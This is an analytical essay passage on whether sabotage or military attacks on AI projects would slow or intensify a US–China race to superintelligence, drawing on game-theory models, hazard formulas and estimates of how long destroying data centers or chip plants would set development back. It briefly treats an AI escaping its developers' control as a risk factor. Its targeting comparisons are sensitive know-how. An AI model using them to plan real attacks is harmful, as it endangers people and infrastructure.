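Secrecy also has drawbacks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that extreme measures such as constant surveillance and air-gapping (cutting computers off from outside networks) would be expensive and might deter talented people from joining. A closed project also cannot publish its methods, so outside researchers cannot find its mistakes or build on its results. Governments are often slow, too. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted," as it had been with the atomic bomb. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and his colleague Leo Szilard believed that government slowness had delayed the bomb by at least a year.

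A government that responds to sabotage by restricting its researchers and rebuilding its supply chain may slow its own work more than the saboteur did. This is the best reply to the claim that an attack would speed up the race. But the rival might not see the delay. Beijing, for example, might not be able to tell whether an American project had lost a year to vetting and construction or had only stopped publicizing its work.

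The argument is weakest in assuming that AI projects can be kept secret. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide an attempt to build superintelligence, because the electricity use, construction, supply chains and movements of researchers would reveal it. This applies especially to the trillion-dollar computing cluster that Aschenbrenner imagined, but less to the work done inside it. A rival might know exactly where the project was and have little idea how close it was to success. Jason Ross Arnold feared this situation in his essay for AI Frontiers.

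Spies might discover what a secret AI project is doing. Harris and Harris think that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. One researcher told them that his colleagues joked about working at "the leading Chinese AI lab." Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for the United States. If foreign spies can steal the project's results, rivals keep pace and the United States gains no lead. If they can't, rivals fall behind and may resort to force. Protection therefore raises the danger of attack most when it works well against spies but is still incomplete against missiles. The danger is greater if the government has also gathered the work in one place, because a single strike could then do far more damage.

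### What an attack teaches about the prize

Attacking another great power's AI industry would risk war, so the victim could infer that the attacker probably believes advanced AI will be decisive. The victim's leaders may then value AI more highly themselves, leading them to increase budgets, shorten safety testing and treat delay as defeat. The larger budgets would alarm their rival further, while the shorter tests would make accidents more likely, and therefore domestic clampdowns too.

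This could matter most for China. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story that it is. American policy has also been inconsistent, since Washington has allowed conditional exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race might eventually compel China to join one. An American strike on Chinese data centers would give China a much stronger reason to do so.

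A change in officials' beliefs about the advantage of reaching AGI first could also change what they are willing to do. In a RAND exercise, *Infinite Potential*, participants who thought this advantage was large more seriously considered measures that might help American AI but destabilize relations with China.

Racing reduces safety because careful development is slower. Rendall and colleagues expect racers to take time and money from research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and to find it harder to cooperate on that research. They quote a warning from the proponents of MAIM that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

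Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could reach that point by reasoning calmly. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10 percent chance that a superintelligence they build will escape their control. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would be just as bad for the United States. A government concerned only with its own survival goes ahead, because the risk of losing control is smaller than the risk of China building one. By the same reasoning, if Chinese sabotage persuades American leaders that the chance of China getting there first is really 40 percent, they should tolerate any risk of losing control up to 40 percent, even though the AI is no safer than before.

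Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would be disastrous under the assumptions its advocates usually make, and they don't conclude that racing is inevitable. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally. Rivals would then have good reason to attack the leader. A system powerful enough to defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and its capabilities would probably have to grow too fast for safety research to keep up. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give them enormous power over their own country.

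If leaders understand all this, each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table, read in the usual order, reverses the last two numbers, but the text requires them this way round.) Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Then

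- holding back is worth 10*p* on average
- racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*.

Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent. Even a suspicious government could have that much trust, so Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification would be enough to support an agreement.

An attack threatens this result in two ways. It lowers *p*, because a rival that bombs data centers seems less likely to hold back. It may also raise what leaders think they would gain by racing alone. If they value that gain at 9 instead of 2, they need to be at least 50 percent sure that their rival will hold back before they do the same. If they value it at more than 10, no amount of trust is enough, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

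The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about what leaders would learn from the attack. They might learn little. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and such policymakers could treat an act of sabotage as ordinary hostility. Leaders might instead conclude that the race itself has become too dangerous. Katzke and Futerman hope that once leaders understand the danger, the prospect of war alone will be enough to enforce an agreement.

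The more aggressive lesson seems more likely after an attack by a foreign enemy, because the victim then has a rival to beat. Domestic interests would push the same way. Rendall and colleagues trace much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat to the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign dangers. They also note that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for alignment. A government with those priorities already accepts half of the lesson Katzke and Futerman want it to learn, and an attack would reinforce that half.

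### A wider lead for the stronger side

An attack by the stronger side increases the danger even if its victim does not respond. The leader is then further ahead and may reach superintelligence with no competitor close enough to restrain it. Before that happens, the weaker state has a last chance to act and little hope of winning peacefully.

Katzke and Futerman think a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, don't know how far the project has got, or expect to have a good chance of winning themselves. They consider the first two unlikely. The third requires a close race, in which neither side can spare time for precautions. If the leader cripples its competitor, the pressure to rush eases, but the competitor loses hope of winning and the risk of war rises.

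Power would also become more concentrated inside the leading country. A superintelligence that could defeat foreign armies could presumably defeat opposition at home, and very few people would control it, whether one company, the head of a project, or a part of the security services. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely. A project developed hastily and in secret would have had almost no democratic oversight. Rendall and colleagues likewise object that an American monopoly could empower dictators within the United States.

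Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion about who should be in control. He feared that the head of a private company with a superintelligence could overthrow the government, and he thought the military chain of command, with its courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders, was a safer place for such power. His argument for public over private control is weaker if officials themselves could misuse a system so capable that they no longer need those officers' cooperation.

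He also gave the best argument for a wide lead. As Rendall and colleagues recount it, he wanted the United States to stay far enough ahead that it could give up some of its lead to make its AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. If he was right, an attack that set China back might make the rest of the takeoff safer. They reply that the plan needs too many things to go well. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. The United States would also have to care enough about safety to give up some of its lead for it.

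The doubtful step in this argument is that a technical lead would bring real power over other countries. Fearon concludes that AGI would give its owner only limited leverage over a state like China, which could respond to a serious enough threat by creating nuclear risks of its own. He also expects delays between an idea and its use, because weapons have to be engineered and manufactured, and people or robots trained to operate them. These delays might cancel out the extra research lead that the leader gains from an attack.

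Theft could also shorten the lead. National security professionals described to Harris and Harris a scenario in which an American laboratory comes close to superintelligence and China steals what it needs to reproduce the work. China then sabotages the laboratory in a way it can deny, and leading Chinese companies finish developing superintelligence themselves. This shock would put China ahead, and the Americans may not know until too late that they were attacked.

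It is therefore hard to predict which side a series of attacks would favor. Mueller describes the American AI industry as large and diverse enough to be difficult to cripple, and China's as more centrally controlled, which suggests equal attacks would hurt China more. But he also compares such an exchange to chess, where a losing player might trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If the leader has more to lose, an exchange of attacks can narrow the gap even when both sides suffer.

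### Retaliation

A state that suffers an attack may strike back to punish the attacker and deter another attack. The original attacker then has a grievance of its own, and each round makes the next seem more normal. Retaliation tends to escalate because, to deter, it has to hurt more than the attack did, a point Mueller makes in explaining how to threaten it. Cyberattacks, sabotage and missile strikes put few of the attacker's troops at risk, so the victim has to punish the attacking country itself. Damaging its AI industry may not be enough, since a state that is losing the race could consider that loss acceptable.

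Mueller also considers ways to make threats of retaliation more believable. A government could put likely targets near civilians, so that everyone would expect an attack to escalate. The remote sites that MAIM's proponents prefer would instead make sabotage easier to contemplate.

A state that has lost six months to sabotage can recover its relative position by setting its rival back six months, so it has a reason to retaliate even if it isn't angry and cares little about its reputation. Harris and Harris want an American project to work from the beginning alongside an "offensive counterintelligence motion" that disrupts similar projects abroad, and they want any new AI capability that could gain time to go quickly into those operations. If the US and a rival both ran their projects this way, each would sabotage the other routinely, without having to decide to retaliate, and would experience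 the other's sabotage as aggression.

The victim of an attack may still not respond. It may not know who attacked it, or it may be afraid to act, particularly against a nuclear power. Mueller observes that in the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out their threats when their red lines were crossed. He thinks leaders are generally averse to knowingly taking large risks when they go to war, and that wars between states have been rare in the past 80 years despite plenty of hostility. A credible threat of retaliation can also prevent the initial attack.

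That threat is most credible against large attacks, so the cycle is more likely to begin with covert sabotage, which may provoke an equally covert response or none at all. The cycle could continue at that level for years without a war. It becomes more dangerous if someone exposes an operation, or if one side's sabotage does more damage than intended.

It could also continue by mistake. Fearon expects that AGI would help states penetrate each other's military computers, leaving commanders unsure whether a failure was an enemy's work or their own fault. He thinks this would slightly favor peace, because a state that doubts its own systems will hesitate to start a complex operation. The effect might be less peaceful on a laboratory that has already discovered one act of sabotage. Training runs fail for many innocent reasons, but the laboratory would now suspect sabotage each time. Rendall and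 colleagues add that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its forces. Both governments might then expect to win.

### When protection calms a rival

If attacks have these effects, it makes sense to discourage them by showing that they would fail. Frelinger and Mueller base their AGI Rideout strategy on that idea. In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" an attack survives it and can still respond. They want the United States to make its AI industry similarly resilient and to develop defenses against whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals acquire. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race goes, and to leave American leaders as many options as possible in a world with advanced AI. It takes no position on how fast AI should advance and does not require the United States to win the race.

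Mueller's chapter gives a reason to think this would calm a rivalry. Most measures that protect an AI industry add little offensive power, and many forms of resilience threaten nobody. A backup data center, for example, is mostly useful to its owner, whereas a new bomber worries a country's neighbors because it can attack as well as defend. Resilience measures may also partly pay for themselves. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests that small advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge, although he is writing about everyday AI accidents, not foreign attacks.

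But Mueller also warns that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." A rival that counts on being able to sabotage a dangerous project will see protection as the loss of its last safeguard. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also flawed, because a survivable data center keeps its owner in the race and, if superintelligence is decisive, able to win. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1990 joint statement, which Katzke and Futerman cite, to prioritize highly survivable weapons and so remove the incentive for a first strike. Such weapons let their owner retaliate but don't bring it closer to victory.

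An illustrative calculation shows when protecting an AI project would calm a rival and when it would provoke one. Suppose China expects to lose 100 units of value if an American project achieves dominance, and 50 units from retaliation and the risk of war if it attacks the project. An attack today would have an 80 percent chance of stopping the project, but only a 20 percent chance once the Americans have finished protecting it. China does not know whether the project will ever become dangerous.

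While the project remains exposed, China does best to wait, provided it would notice the danger in time, because it can still attack later. Once the project is protected, an attack is no longer worthwhile, because it would work only 20 percent of the time, preventing an average loss of 20 but causing a loss of 50. China therefore has to attack before the protection is complete or not at all. If *r* is the probability that the project will become dangerous, an immediate attack is worthwhile only if 0.8 × *r* × 100 is greater than 50, which means that *r* must be greater than 62.5 percent. Protection removes the motive to attack if *r* is below that figure, but leads China to attack sooner if *r* is above it.

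The effect of protection therefore depends heavily on its timing. A government that adds backup sites gradually, while its rival is still skeptical about superintelligence, can expect them to have a calming effect. After a shock such as an attack, the government wants protection most urgently, but building it is also most provocative because both sides already believe that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Harris and Harris describe lead times of years for essential infrastructure, and the rival could see its opportunity closing throughout that time.

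Protection also does little to deter cyberattacks that carry no serious risk for the attacker. As Mueller notes, a state may as well try such an attack even when it will probably fail. Good security can still reduce the damage and help identify who was responsible.

The other half of the Rideout strategy, defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, could be more reliable because it changes what a state stands to lose. Suppose China had such defenses and expected to lose 60 from American success instead of 100. An attack that worked 80 percent of the time would prevent an expected loss of 48 but cause a loss of 50, so China would have no reason to strike even if it were certain that the American project would succeed. But American defenses would reduce only America's fear of China, and hence its own temptation to attack. To reduce China's fear of America, China would need equally good defenses,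 and the United States would have to be willing to let it have them.

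## What game theory and simple feedback models show

The United States could also promise China never to use advanced AI against it, but the promise would be hard to believe because the United States could later break it. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out when this commitment problem alone is enough to cause a war, even between states that fully know each other's strength and aims.

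### Why a rising state cannot always buy peace

Suppose that two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war costs each side 0.2, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on. The declining state would win with a probability of 0.7 now but only 0.2 later. (These numbers are illustrative and not Powell's.) If it fights now, it can expect

2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2.

If the declining state keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize now, which is worth 1. In the second period, a war would be worth 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 to it, so the rising state would no longer have to offer it anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 in total, which is less than the value of attacking now, so the declining state attacks.

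The war is wasteful, and the rising state gets only 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4 from it. If it instead gave up everything now and 0.4 later, the declining state would end up with 1.4 and the rising state with 0.6, which is better for both. But nothing would make the rising state hand over the 0.4 once it was strong.

The example assumes the rising state dictates the terms in the second period. If the declining state could make a final offer, it could keep 0.4, because a war would bring the rising state only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Peace would then be worth 1.4 to the declining state, and there would be no war. Powell's stricter condition allows for this. In his analysis, war is unavoidable if power shifts by more in one period than the surplus the two sides preserve by not fighting. When very patient states bargain indefinitely and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a single shift of more than 25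 percentage points in the chance of winning makes war unavoidable.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the example now has three periods, the declining state's chance of winning falls by the same amount *s* each period, and the rising state still sets the terms. For the declining state, fighting now is worth 3 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.9. Waiting is worth at most 1 now plus the value of a war in the next period, 2 × (0.7 − *s*) − 0.2. The declining state therefore attacks if *s* is greater than 0.15 (15 percentage points per period) and otherwise accepts a deal.

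This is good theoretical support for damping, since a slower takeoff could remove the motive for war. But the slowdown has to bring the shift below the threshold for war. Slowing the shift from 20 points per period to 12 prevents the war, while slowing it from 30 to 20 does not. The threshold also depends on how far ahead leaders look. If they look ten periods ahead, a shift of just over 3 points per period is enough to cause an attack, because the declining state has much more to lose in the later periods.

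Powell finds the same mechanism in preemptive attacks. A state that could gain by striking first but negotiates instead gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. If war destroys a fifth of the prize and striking first raises either side's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points, no division of the prize exists that both sides would prefer to attacking. Sabotage that works only against an unsuspecting victim could create such an advantage.

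Bargaining can also fail over things that are themselves sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938. Advanced chips are plausibly another example, since a country that receives them becomes harder to refuse later. Powell's result is somewhat reassuring here, because small concessions do not lead to war if each changes the balance of power only slightly. In his preferred version of the model, war occurs only after a large jump in that balance, again 25 points if war destroys a fifth of the prize. This fits Mazarr's view that a path of many small steps would be fairly safe.

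A state might also attack a rival because trying to eliminate the threat once can look cheaper than paying to deter it forever. Frelinger and Mueller recommend defenses against AI-enabled weapons, but if each new generation of AI made those defenses obsolete, the state would have to keep paying to replace them, which could make attacking more attractive.

Powell's model has a serious limitation when applied to AI, because it assumes that a war eliminates one side and leaves the other with everything, whereas bombing a data center would not eliminate the rival. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves a commitment problem unless it destroys one of the states. An attack on an AI project usually just postpones the shift in power, and the attacker faces the same choice again when its rival rebuilds. The commitment problem therefore explains why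 a first attack might happen but gives little reason to expect it to be the last.

### Promises that a stronger state would keep

In the two-period example, the rising state can prevent the war by credibly promising the declining state a little more than 0.2 in the second period. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could make this kind of promise. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it had AI that made doing so easy.

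The simplest method is to attach a penalty to breaking the promise. A president could commit publicly to respecting other countries' sovereignty, so that a later breach would damage America's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and a state that had outgrown the international system might care little about its reputation abroad.

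Spending money to prove good intentions works even less well. A state that secretly plans to dominate its rivals has more to gain from being left alone than a peaceful state does, so it would pay at least as much to look peaceful. Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, in which the United States would hand over valuable assets and lose them if it broke its word. In the example, assets worth more than 0.2 would be enough. But if AI made a country vastly richer, even a deposit that is enormous by today's standards might become too small to hold it to its word.

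A state's intentions can also change. New leaders take office, and existing ones may become more ambitious once domination is possible. Even if China correctly judged the current American government to be peaceful, it could not be sure about the next one.

The strongest form of restraint would make domination impossible. American AI systems might lack the necessary abilities, or refuse to use them whoever gave the order. Patell and Guest list several obstacles:

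- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably.
- China would have to verify both that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed.
- A harmless-looking system could still make scientific discoveries that led to weapons.
- It could also help to build a successor without the same limits.

Peace is more attractive to the rival if it is unsure that power will shift. Suppose the shift in the example happens only with probability *q*. If it does not happen, a later war would still be worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 to the declining state, so that state can demand that much. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.5 × (1 − *q*), which beats fighting if *q* is below 60 percent. Patell and Guest note that China might doubt whether decisive AI is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it for domination. If China put these at 80, 70 and 50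 percent, the combined probability would be only 28 percent. Restraint would also not have to last forever if China expected to catch up eventually.

Partial reassurance may therefore be enough, which makes restraint a more realistic remedy than it first appears. But an attack would probably undermine it. If China struck American data centers, the American government would find restraint much harder to defend at home, and China would have good reason to expect revenge.

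### Sabotage, racing and shared risk

In Powell's model, states choose between a settlement and a war. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) gives the United States and China the option of sabotage. In his simplest game, a prisoner's dilemma played once, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries sabotage each other.

Root then adds repeated rounds of play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might make possible. Each addition makes the competition more unstable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually helps players cooperate by letting them punish betrayals later.

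Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give one reason why it might not help here. AGI arrives only once, so a country that wins the race may never face punishment. In their model, each of two countries chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either has accelerated, both suffer a cost *c*, which stands for risks such as losing control of AI or going to war. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability *x* of arriving first, which is less than one half. Accelerating alone is then worthwhile if

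(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* − *B* is 10 and *x* is 0.3, accelerating gains a country 2 on average. With a cost of 1, both countries race, although both would be better off if neither did. With a cost of 3, they face a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

In the repeated version, countries also benefit from ordinary AI progress in every round before AGI arrives. Suppose the cost is 1, as above, and restraint yields 0.2 more per round than racing alone. If each country commits to one pace from the start, restraint is stable only as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below about 17 percent. Two countries might cooperate while AGI seems distant and then abandon restraint when it seems close. A shock that made AGI more distant could restore cooperation if it left the other quantities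 unchanged.

Different shocks would probably change different quantities. An accident that frightened both governments would raise their estimate of *c* and make restraint easier, whereas an attack might raise their estimate of *A* − *B* by convincing them that being first was worth a war. Abraham and colleagues also mention, but leave for later work, the possibility that racing causes minor accidents and the public backlash stalls progress. If the backlash fell mainly on the country that raced, *x* would rise, and at 0.5 accelerating would bring no gain. If it slowed the cautious country just as much, *x* would stay the same and the incentive to race would remain.

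Root also finds that shared risk could make cooperation possible. When he includes cumulative dangers such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology, conditions can arise in which both countries support nonproliferation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) casts doubt on this by comparing the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. Let *V* be the value of a successful nuclear first strike, *π* the probability that it succeeds, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* the cost of preparing it. Striking is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than

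(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*.

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 10, the prize must be worth more than 120 when the strike has an even chance of success, and more than 1,000 when it has a 10 percent chance. Greater potential damage makes a first strike less attractive, because a state that waits avoids the damage. In the AGI race as the paper describes it, a state that waits faces the same risk of catastrophe because its rival goes ahead anyway, so the risk does not deter it from racing.

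The disagreement is about whether one country's restraint reduces the danger when its rival continues. It does if every reckless project adds to the total risk. But if one reckless project is enough to cause disaster, restraint protects a country only when its rival also stops, and cooperation depends on each country being able to check that the other has stopped.

### What rivals know about each other's progress

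Easier checking has a disadvantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that rivals may take more risks when they know how advanced the others are. In the paper's model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

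How much safety the teams give up depends partly on their enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

- 0 if no team knows any team's capability, including its own
- 33 percent if each team knows only its own
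- 42 percent if everyone knows everything.

A team that knows nothing and cuts its safety slightly loses at least as much from the added risk of disaster as it gains. When every team knows everything, a leader with a close rival knows exactly how far to cut its safety. It sets its safety level at its lead in capability divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1.

In this example, the risk of disaster falls from 42 percent with full information to 33 percent with private knowledge. This complicates the claim that shocks are dangerous because they push AI projects into secrecy. State control might also reduce the risk by merging competing companies. With full information and the same enmity and capabilities, the risk is 67 percent for five teams and 42 percent for two.

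But an attack would also increase enmity. If the leader is ahead by 0.4 and enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 60 percent. The lead would have to double to offset this. An attack by the leader might achieve that, but an attack by a laggard would shrink the lead and raise the risk further.

Even in the model, secrecy does not always help, and full information can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67 percent with full information and 78 percent with private knowledge. The model also leaves out war and inspections, and its teams don't assume the worst about a hidden rival, as a frightened government might. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder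 to reach, so even where it makes rivals less reckless, it may make the race harder for them to end.

### A test for damping or amplification

These models explain why governments might race, attack or hold back, but none of them shows how one shock leads to the next. A simple formula can combine the opposing effects, but it is an illustration that nobody has fitted to data.

Suppose that a shock cuts the speed of AI progress by a fraction *d*, and that the extra effort it provokes restores a fraction *r*. The new speed is then 1 − *d* + *r* times the old one. The shock also creates hostility, which multiplies the hazard by 1 + *a*. Finally, the yearly hazard varies with the speed of progress raised to the power *e*. If *e* is 1, halving the speed halves the hazard. If *e* is 2, it cuts the hazard to a quarter, and if *e* is 0, speed makes no difference. The new hazard divided by the old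 one is

(1 − *d* + *r*)^*e* × (1 + *a*).

A result below 1 means damping, and a result above 1 means amplification. Secrecy, a higher estimate of the prize, a wider lead and retaliation affect the result by changing *r* or *a*.

If *e* is 1, *d* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.1, progress is 20 percent slower after the shock. If hostility adds 20 percent to the hazard, the result is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, which is slight damping. If it adds 40 percent, the result is 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, which is amplification. An observer who measured only AI progress would see the same slowdown in both cases. The break-even point is 25 percent, but it would be about 56 percent if *e* were 2, because the slowdown would then reduce the hazard more. If *e* were 0, any added hostility would mean amplification.

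The formula has weaknesses. A shock's effects on speed and hostility may fade at different rates; for example, hostility might last for decades, while a company rebuilds its data center in two years. A single exponent also cannot describe a threshold like the one in the three-period example, where a modest slowdown either removes the motive for war or achieves almost nothing.

### Hazard per year and hazard per unit of progress

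The test must also account for duration, because a slower takeoff lasts longer. The expected number of shocks before AI reaches a given capability is the yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years it takes to get there. Halving the speed doubles the number of years, so the expected number of shocks halves if *e* is 2, stays the same if *e* is 1, and doubles if *e* is 0.

The following results are for a shock that slows progress by 20 percent and adds 20 percent to the hazard through hostility. They are measured relative to a course without the shock.

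| Value of *e* | Yearly hazard | Expected further shocks before a given capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

When *e* is 1, the shock makes each year slightly safer but adds 20 percent to the expected number of further shocks on the way to the same capability. The damping argument holds only if the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, and by enough to outweigh any added hostility.

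A one-time setback helps even less. Suppose an attack stops a project for a year, after which progress resumes at its old speed. Even if no shocks occur during that year, the project still has just as far to go, so the expected number of further shocks is the same as before, or higher if the attack has increased hostility. The delay reduces that number only if governments use it to change something, for example by agreeing on inspections.

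In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a related distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid impact, accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, while a step risk comes from moving to a new situation. In the formula, *e* is 0 for a pure state risk. It is 1 for a step risk of fixed size, because the move carries the same total risk however long it takes, and greater than 1 if hurrying makes the step more dangerous.

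Bostrom applies the distinction between state and step risks to human survival. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of his book, a big reason he finds fast progress in computer hardware undesirable is that he considers the state risks of the world before advanced AI low compared with the step risk of AI itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) also separate state risks from transition risks in *Existential Risk and Growth*, where they examine how the speed of technological progress affects the chance of an existential catastrophe. The comparison is harder for shocks provoked by AI progress, because much of the state risk comes from the AI race.

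Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree along these lines in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Kreps treats the approach to AGI mainly as a state risk. She compares it to the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. If the chance of a shock were a constant 1 percent per year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one would be about 14 percent over 15 years and 26 percent over 30.

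Brundage expects a much shorter approach. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A two-year approach would need a hazard of 15 percent per year to be as dangerous as Kreps's 30 years at 1 percent. Brundage's evidence suggests that speed could raise the hazard by shortening safety testing. Companies sometimes used to hold finished models back for many months, but now they typically give outside testers a few days to a few weeks. If companies released models twice as often and tested each one equally well, accidents per year would double, and *e* would be 1. If they also tested each model less, accidents would more than double, and *e* would be greater than 1.

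Kreps has a moderate form of transparency in mind. Governments would see signs of each other's progress, such as test results and the scale of training runs. She hopes that AGI will help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate, but concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. The collection's editors think the outcome of the dispute will probably depend on whether Brundage is right about the effects of competitive pressure, and on whether that pressure makes transparency less likely.

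Better information does not guarantee peace either. Powell notes that after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. This made Britain readier to fight. If countries in an AI race could see each other's progress, and one was about to gain a decisive advantage, the other might lose the doubts that had kept it from attacking.

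Kreps and Brundage can both be partly right, because they describe different shocks. Crises caused by misjudgment may accumulate with time, while accidents caused by haste depend on speed. Suppose that at the current speed we expect 0.05 shocks of each kind per year, and that the accident rate grows with the square of the speed while the rate of misjudgment crises stays constant. A two-year takeoff then brings an expected 0.2 shocks. At half the speed, the combined rate falls to 0.0625 per year, but the takeoff lasts four years, so the expected total rises to 0.25. At twice the speed, the combined rate rises to 0.25 per year and the takeoff lasts one year, which also gives a total of 0.25.

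In this illustration, the current speed is the least dangerous, but only as long as governments can see each other's projects as well as they do now. If an attack halves the speed but drives projects into secrecy, doubling the hazard of misjudgment, the expected number of shocks rises from 0.2 to 0.45. If governments instead agree to halve the speed, and inspections halve the hazard of misjudgment, the expected number falls from 0.2 to 0.15.

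## How long an attack would set AI development back

Whether an attack could halve the speed of AI progress depends on what it destroys. Missiles can wreck expensive data centers, power stations and chip plants, but most of the knowledge behind AI would survive. A company can copy a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to another site like any other file. The algorithms are in papers, code and researchers' heads, and most researchers would be far from the data centers during an attack.

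A victim that lost its data centers would usually still have its best model and methods when it started again, provided someone had stored copies of the files elsewhere. A project that keeps very few copies of its weights, to protect them from theft, is easier to destroy. If a training run was under way, the victim could also lose any progress it hadn't saved elsewhere.

### Destroying chips or destroying chip production

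*Data Insights*, a series by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If the total stock of AI computing power grows at the same rate, it doubles about every nine months, so an attack that destroyed half of it would set the stock back by about nine months.

What happens next depends on the chip plants. Call today's stock 1. Without an attack, it would grow to 2.5 after one year and 6.25 after two. If an attack destroys 0.5 but chip production continues as normal, the stock reaches 2.0 after one year and 5.75 after two. The setback in years at any point is

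ln(normal stock / actual stock) / ln 2.5,

which gives about three months after one year and one month after two. The destroyed chips were half of everything at the time, but they soon become a small fraction of what the plants have made since.

If the attack instead spares the existing chips but halves production, the stock grows from 1 to 1.75 in the first year, when it would normally have reached 2.5. It reaches about 3.6 after two years, and the setback keeps growing.

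| Time after the attack | Half the stock destroyed | Production halved |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 9 months | none |
| 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 1 year | 3 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 1 month | 7 months |
| Long run | approaches zero | approaches 9 months |

Attacks on data centers and chip plants set AI development back equally after nine months. Attacking data centers does more damage if the takeoff ends sooner, while attacking chip plants does more if it lasts longer.

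The calculation assumes that chips never wear out and that production otherwise follows its normal course. Wear makes little difference because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock at this growth rate even if chips lasted forever. The assumption about production matters more. Even halved production has to keep growing 2.5-fold per year, so investors must keep paying for expansion after the attack. If an attack stopped all production for a year and growth then resumed from where it had left off, the setback would stay at 12 months. A frightened government might also spend more than it would have without the attack, which would shorten the setback.

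The setback also depends on how fast total compute is growing. An older estimate from Epoch AI put that growth at about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. At that rate, losing half the stock would set development back seven months. If growth fell to 1.5-fold per year, the same loss would initially set it back more than 20 months. After a year, the setback would still be 12 months.

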